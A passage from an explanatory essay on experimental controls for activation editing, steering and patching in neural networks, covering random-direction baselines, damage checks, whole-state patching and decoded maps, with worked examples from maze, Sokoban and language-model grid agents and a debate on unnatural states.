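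| Test unrelated skills after the edit | The edit causes general damage |
| Vary the strength | The chosen strength was too low or too high |
| Read the edited fact at later layers | Later layers restored the old fact |
| Patch in the whole state from a donor | No edit at this place could change the behavior |

Researchers should first show the agent the same world in its input, because if the agent fails there, the edit is hard to interpret. Stan, for example, failed on mazes with an extra connection before anyone edited its activations. This control can also show that the agent has the skill. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), language-model agents often failed because they didn't take into account what they had just observed. Their success rates rose markedly when the researchers added a description of the true situation to their input, so the agents could reason well enough once they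 had the right information.

Writing the unedited state back into the network checks whether the editing procedure itself changes the output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which uses patching to study why models write words they have been told to avoid, reports that patching nothing reproduced the original probability exactly. When the procedure only copies activations, this check mostly catches programming errors. It is harder to pass when the procedure runs the state through a sparse autoencoder or a diffusion model, since either can change activations that nobody meant to edit.

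A stricter test patches in activations from a different input that encodes the same fact. When Mini and colleagues patched in cheese channels from another maze with the cheese in the same place, the agent's preferred move still changed in 11 percent of cases. Copying the original activations back would not have revealed this.

### What a random edit can show

If random edits of equal size often send the agent to B, a success with the real edit is weak evidence that its direction mattered. If they leave the agent walking normally, size alone probably doesn't explain a failure with the real edit. But an activation vector has thousands of dimensions, so a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any direction the network uses. A random edit may have little effect because later layers barely respond to changes in that direction.

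In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) therefore match edits by how much they disrupt the model instead of by length. They use KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes, to measure how far each edit shifts the model's word probabilities on unrelated text. They then adjust each edit's strength until all the edits cause about the same shift.

They used this method to test a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. They compared its average effect with those of three groups of 320 directions:

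- None of the purely random directions had a larger effect.
- None of the random directions within the eight main directions of natural variation did either.
- Four directions did when the researchers built them from the vector's own examples, randomly swapping which answer in each pair counted as sycophantic.

Under the threshold set in advance, the vector beat the first two groups but not the third. However, all four directions that beat it pointed largely the same way as the vector, with cosine similarities above 0.8. Swapping the labels had not reliably removed the information it was supposed to remove. A control that is too different from the real edit is easy to beat, but making it more similar risks including the same edit.

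Random edits can also have effects. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steers a model's stories toward or away from events it classifies as social. At the two highest steering strengths, a random direction lowered the rate of social events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. The real edits still differed from the random direction by 18 to 34 points in the intended directions. The paper notes that one random direction is a limited control, because another might behave differently.

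Researchers can also make the same edit in a place where it shouldn't matter. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* applies its edits at one token and at the token right after it. The edits moved the activations about equally far from their usual state in both places but had markedly different effects on the model's stated confidence, so distance from the usual state can't explain the difference.

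Some successes are hard to attribute to disruption. Bush and colleagues also edited their Sokoban agent's plan in levels it normally fails, and some of these edits helped it solve them. Random damage might push an agent onto a longer route, but is unlikely to produce a working solution to a puzzle.

### Damage and strength

An agent that can still do other things after an edit has probably not suffered general damage. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used this check to choose the steering strength. He steered four language models on seven behaviors, such as refusal and sycophancy. For each behavior, he chose the strength that had the largest effect while keeping drops in performance on three tests of knowledge and reasoning within a fixed limit. He then tested the model at that strength on new questions.

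When the limit on loss was one percentage point, only 37.5 percent of the chosen edits kept their effect and stayed within the limit on the new questions. The figure was 72.7 percent with a three-point limit and 76.8 percent with a five-point limit. The low first figure doesn't necessarily mean that those edits did more harm, because Raj required statistical confidence that the loss was below the limit, and a loss of one point is hard to rule out with 1,200 to 1,500 questions per test.

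Some edits that passed all three tests still damaged abilities the tests didn't cover, so it matters which skills a researcher checks. For the maze agent, she could test whether it still avoids walls and finds the top-right corner when there is no cheese. Those skills use many of the same later layers as walking to B. But an edit could damage only the part of the network that handles cheese, and the agent would still pass both tests.

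Varying the strength of an edit can expose a failure caused by a poor choice of scale. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained models to give wrong answers, then steered them along a direction associated with doing so. At one fixed strength, two of seven runs showed no effect. Scaling the strength to the typical length of each model's activation vectors produced some effect in every run.

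A change in behavior has to follow a sensible pattern to count as evidence. One Llama model answered wrongly 53 percent of the time without an edit, 80 percent with the direction added at strength 1, and 78 percent with it subtracted at the same strength. If the direction controlled wrong answers, subtracting it should have reduced them. The researchers drew no causal conclusion because the effects were small relative to the noise and didn't change steadily with strength.

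### Whether the edit lasted

A later layer can undo an edit. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) discusses earlier evidence of self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate when researchers remove an earlier part. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) finds a related problem with two common methods for changing a stored fact by editing a model's weights. These methods suppress other pathways to the old fact without erasing them, so the old fact can return under a different prompt.

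Later layers can undo an edit, and probing them for the edited fact can reveal this. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which researchers removed a property at one layer, but a new probe could often still find it at later layers. If an edit moves the maze agent's representation of the cheese away from A, but a probe two layers later finds it back at A, the agent's walk to A is not evidence against cheese-seeking.

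The researcher should use a different probe for this check from the one that guided the edit, because an edit can satisfy the original probe without changing much else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, trained separate probes on separate data. They used them to measure two things:

- Completeness is how fully the edit changed the intended fact.
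- Selectivity is how little it changed other facts.

One study tested edits to BERT, an older language model, on sentences such as "the boy with the keys" followed by a missing verb. An edit might change the representation of "boy" from singular to plural. If an independent probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.8, completeness is 0.8. If the edit also disturbs the representation of "keys", selectivity falls.

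Canby and colleagues combine completeness (C) and selectivity (S) with a harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either score is low. For example, if C is 0.8 and S is 0.5, the result is about 0.62. They found a trade-off between the two scores, and no method was reliable at every layer. Edits that replaced one value with another did far better than edits meant to erase the value. More reliable edits also had larger effects on the model's answers, so a weak effect may mean only that the edit was unreliable.

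Even if an edit is complete by a probe's measure, it may miss what the network uses. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) studies a model that makes up answers about people and things that don't exist. A mean-difference direction perfectly separated real subjects from invented ones. But steering with that direction, which was meant to make the model refuse more often, made it refuse less often and make up more answers. Steering with another direction partly worked, reducing made-up answers from about 70 to 40 percent.

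### The most an edit could achieve

A whole-state patch, which replaces the whole state at one place with the state from a reference run, shows how much any edit there might achieve. *RolloutFaith* (2026), which studies models that predict video frames, uses this patch before judging smaller edits at the same place. If the patch redirects the agent but a smaller edit doesn't, the problem is the smaller edit. If neither works, the researcher may be editing the wrong place.

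The effect of patching the whole state isn't a strict ceiling, since Tanyel and Ayvaz showed that a patch along one direction can sometimes have a larger effect. The ceiling can also be high for a trivial reason. *Refit the Probe* (2026) notes that patching the last layer at the token where a model gives its answer always restores the right answer, because nothing after that point draws on the other tokens. Patching one layer earlier in the same model still restored nearly all of the right answers, but removing the probe's direction there did little harm. So the layer mattered, even though the probe's direction was a poor guide to how the model used it.

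It also helps to run the test on a case where the answer is known. *SteerCheck* treats a negative result as uninterpretable until some other edit has passed the same test. It uses an edit that makes a model continue English text in French, which passed in two model families. For the maze agent, a researcher could train a second agent with the cheese in random places, so that heading for one corner brings little reward. If the same edit also fails to redirect that agent, its failure in the first is weak evidence about the first agent's goals.

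None of these controls fully protects against a false success. Liu and Chen conclude that one can't tell from the edited state alone whether an edit gave the right answer for the right reason.

### A language-model agent that ignored most edits

An experiment by Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, shows how important the controls are. The agent was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, acting in a 9-by-9 grid written as text. The agent has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal square. At each step it sees the whole grid, writes out its reasoning and chooses one of four moves.

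The researchers edited activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, or fewer if the reasoning was shorter. They had found that a probe there could predict how decided the model was. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the true values, compared with 0.64 for predictions based on the length of the reasoning. Then they tried to redirect the model to a particular move:

| What they changed | How often the model switched to the intended move |
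|---|---|
| Added a direction associated with that move | 3.6% |
| Added a random direction of equal size | 3.6% |
| Copied a low-dimensional part of the state from a donor | 0% |
| Copied the whole 12-token state from a donor | 20.8% |
| Added a sentence calling that move correct | 62.5–100% |

The sentence named the model's second choice. It worked every time when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70 percent, and 62.5 percent of the time when that probability was at least 95 percent. A neutral sentence changed the model's preferred move in only 9.6 percent of cases, so the content of the sentence mattered.

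The targeted direction did no better than the random one, so it had no measurable effect of its own. But the whole-state patch worked only about a fifth of the time, even at the best layer tested, so there was little reason to expect much from a smaller edit in the same place. The reasoning usually ran to more than a thousand tokens, and later layers could still draw on the unedited tokens and on the grid itself. An incomplete edit is therefore a plausible explanation for the lack of effect.

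The whole-state patch had a specific effect. It changed the model's move in 25 percent of cases, mostly to the donor's move. If those changes had been spread randomly among the other three moves, only about 8 percent of all cases would have matched the donor. Skipping a component in one layer changed up to 29.2 percent of moves without targeting a particular move. Counting every change as a success would therefore have ranked this disruption above the patch.

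The inserted sentences show that the model could choose the other moves. But they only state that a particular move is correct and don't present the model with a different world, so they can't show whether the agent would find its way to a goal square in a new place.

Even if the activation edits had worked perfectly, they wouldn't have tested what the agent was trying to reach either, because they targeted the action rather than the map. The probe also predicted how decided the model was, not which move it preferred. There is no particular reason to expect that the activations that show how decided the model is are a good place to edit its preferred move.

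Okcu and colleagues conclude only that the edits they tried can't reliably control the action. They say the results don't rule out that the model makes causal use of the information. They also had no steering direction known to work in this model, so they couldn't run a positive control.

### When the whole map changes

Arghal and colleagues earlier edited the map itself in the same model. They made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal square. They kept only pairs where the best moves differed and the model chose a best move in both grids without any patch, which rules out a lack of skill.

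Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs, whether the researchers replaced activations for the whole grid, for only the changed squares, or for tokens just before or after the reasoning. Patching every layer at once always changed the move when done at the grid tokens or at the token right before the answer. In another 144 runs, the donor called for the same move, and the model's move never changed.

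Without the all-layer patch, a researcher might have taken the 456 failures as strong evidence that the model doesn't use the goal's position. The successful patches make an incomplete edit a far more likely explanation. But they are almost the same as giving the model the other grid as input, so they provide little evidence about how it turns the goal's position into a move. The 144 stable runs are reassuring only if those patches changed something inside the network, because a patch that does nothing would also produce stable runs.

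### Judging actions against the agent's own map

A researcher can avoid broken states by not editing. Arghal and colleagues used a probe to decode the model's map of the grid at each step, then calculated the best moves on that map. If the agent's move is wrong in the real grid but right on the decoded map, the failure may come from the map rather than the lack of a goal.

On average, 82.5 percent of the agent's moves were among the best on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9 percent were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that inaccurate maps explain a substantial share of the failures.

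The second figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. In an open grid, two of the four moves are often equally good, so a map with the goal in a random place would also make many wrong moves look right. The decoded map may contain the probe's mistakes as well as the model's. On 7-by-7 grids, 86.6 percent of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right in the real grid, which suggests that the model often had information that the probe failed to decode.

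The researchers also considered several likely positions for the agent and the goal instead of one. Even more moves then counted as correct, and the maps explained the agent's behavior better than the real grid did. They see this as a sign that the agent plans with an uncertain map, though considering more positions also gives each move more chances to count as correct.

Okcu and colleagues extend this approach by estimating how much the agent values each situation, as well as where it believes it is. Their "belief-action gap" is the expected value of the best available move minus that of the move the agent makes. In one example, moving up has an expected value of 3.95, but the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47, so the gap is 1.48. Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 for moves the agent had to make without reasoning and 0.268 for moves it made after reasoning.

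They estimate these values from the agent's own moves, so a small gap shows that the agent is consistent but doesn't show that it seeks the goal square. The estimates also predict new moves poorly. They were right 29.2 percent of the time without reasoning and 45.2 percent after reasoning, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

The study also found three cases where the agent walked into a wall even though it correctly answered a separate question about whether the way was blocked. So a model can have the right information and be able to report it without acting on it. An edit to the map could fail for the same reason.

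Judging actions against a decoded map can help distinguish two possible goals when the agent's map is sometimes wrong in ways that make those goals call for different actions, but it can't create such cases. If the maze agent's map always puts the cheese near the top-right corner, its moves will fit both the goal of reaching the cheese and the goal of reaching the corner, however well the researcher decodes the map.

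### Whether edits should stay natural

Researchers disagree about how much unnatural states can reveal. Grant and colleagues consider it a basic assumption of these experiments that the states are realistic. In an online discussion of steering vectors, one participant made a similar point by comparing a network to a computer program. The participant argued that explaining what a program normally does requires only the code that runs in normal use, not code that would run only if someone tampered with the program's memory.

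The method under discussion searches for vectors with large effects on later activations, without aiming for any particular behavior. It had found behaviors that researchers had trained a model to show only in narrow circumstances. A supporter of the method took this as evidence that such vectors can reveal abilities the model really has, but warned that flexible searches can go wrong, because researchers can optimize the input to make even an untrained network output a chosen fact.

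Another participant asked how anyone could know whether a state is natural, pointed out that people do use strange prompts to attack models, and suggested looking for a prompt that has the same effect as the vector. The person who had made the comparison with a program replied that a search over prompts may be so flexible that finding one would prove little, but accepted that unnatural steering vectors can be useful.

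Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they stimulate or silence brain cells. *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code* (Jazayeri and Afraz, 2017) argues that a missing effect is among the least informative results when stimulation creates a pattern the brain never produces. In one experiment it discusses, silencing part of one side of a mouse's brain did not affect activity that prepares a movement, but silencing both sides disrupted it, apparently because each side can compensate for the other. Unnatural stimulation can also work. In one of the paper's examples, strong stimulation of a visual area makes animals look toward a spot, although people describe the resulting flashes as unlike anything they normally see. According to *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, stimulating about a cubic millimeter of another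 visual area usually produces unnatural activity, and only 3 of 20 images that captured the resulting changes in perception passed as natural.

Testing a network's goal only in natural states can make it hard to tell two goals apart. The cheese and the corner coincided in the maze agent's training, so the most familiar states are the least useful for telling a cheese-seeker from a corner-seeker. Suppose a researcher moves the encoded cheese from one square near the corner to another. The state stays usable, but a cheese-seeker would make the expected move 90 percent of the time and a corner-seeker 80 percent of the time. A failure would then be twice as likely from a corner-seeker as from a cheese-seeker, and a success would be only about 1.1 times as likely from a cheese-seeker as from a corner-seeker.

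Moving the cheese far from the corner separates the goals better but may break the state. If half of such edits break it, the earlier calculation gives 1.8 to 1 for a failure and 2.75 to 1 for a success. In this example, the riskier edit provides almost as much evidence as the safer one when it fails and much more when it succeeds.

Part of the conflict disappears if "natural" includes every state the agent can reach, not just those from training. A picture with real cheese in the bottom left separates the two goals, and the researcher can use its activations as the donor for an edit. The agent may still handle that picture badly, but the researcher can check by watching the agent in the real maze.

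When no valid input separates the goals, or the researcher can't construct one, an unnatural edit may be the only test available. If the edit redirects the agent along a sensible route to several new places, and matched random edits don't, the result is evidence about what the agent can pursue. It is weaker evidence about what guides the agent in ordinary mazes, because the edit may have activated a pathway that is inactive there. A failed edit is little evidence about either unless the same kind of edit works in an agent known to have the goal.
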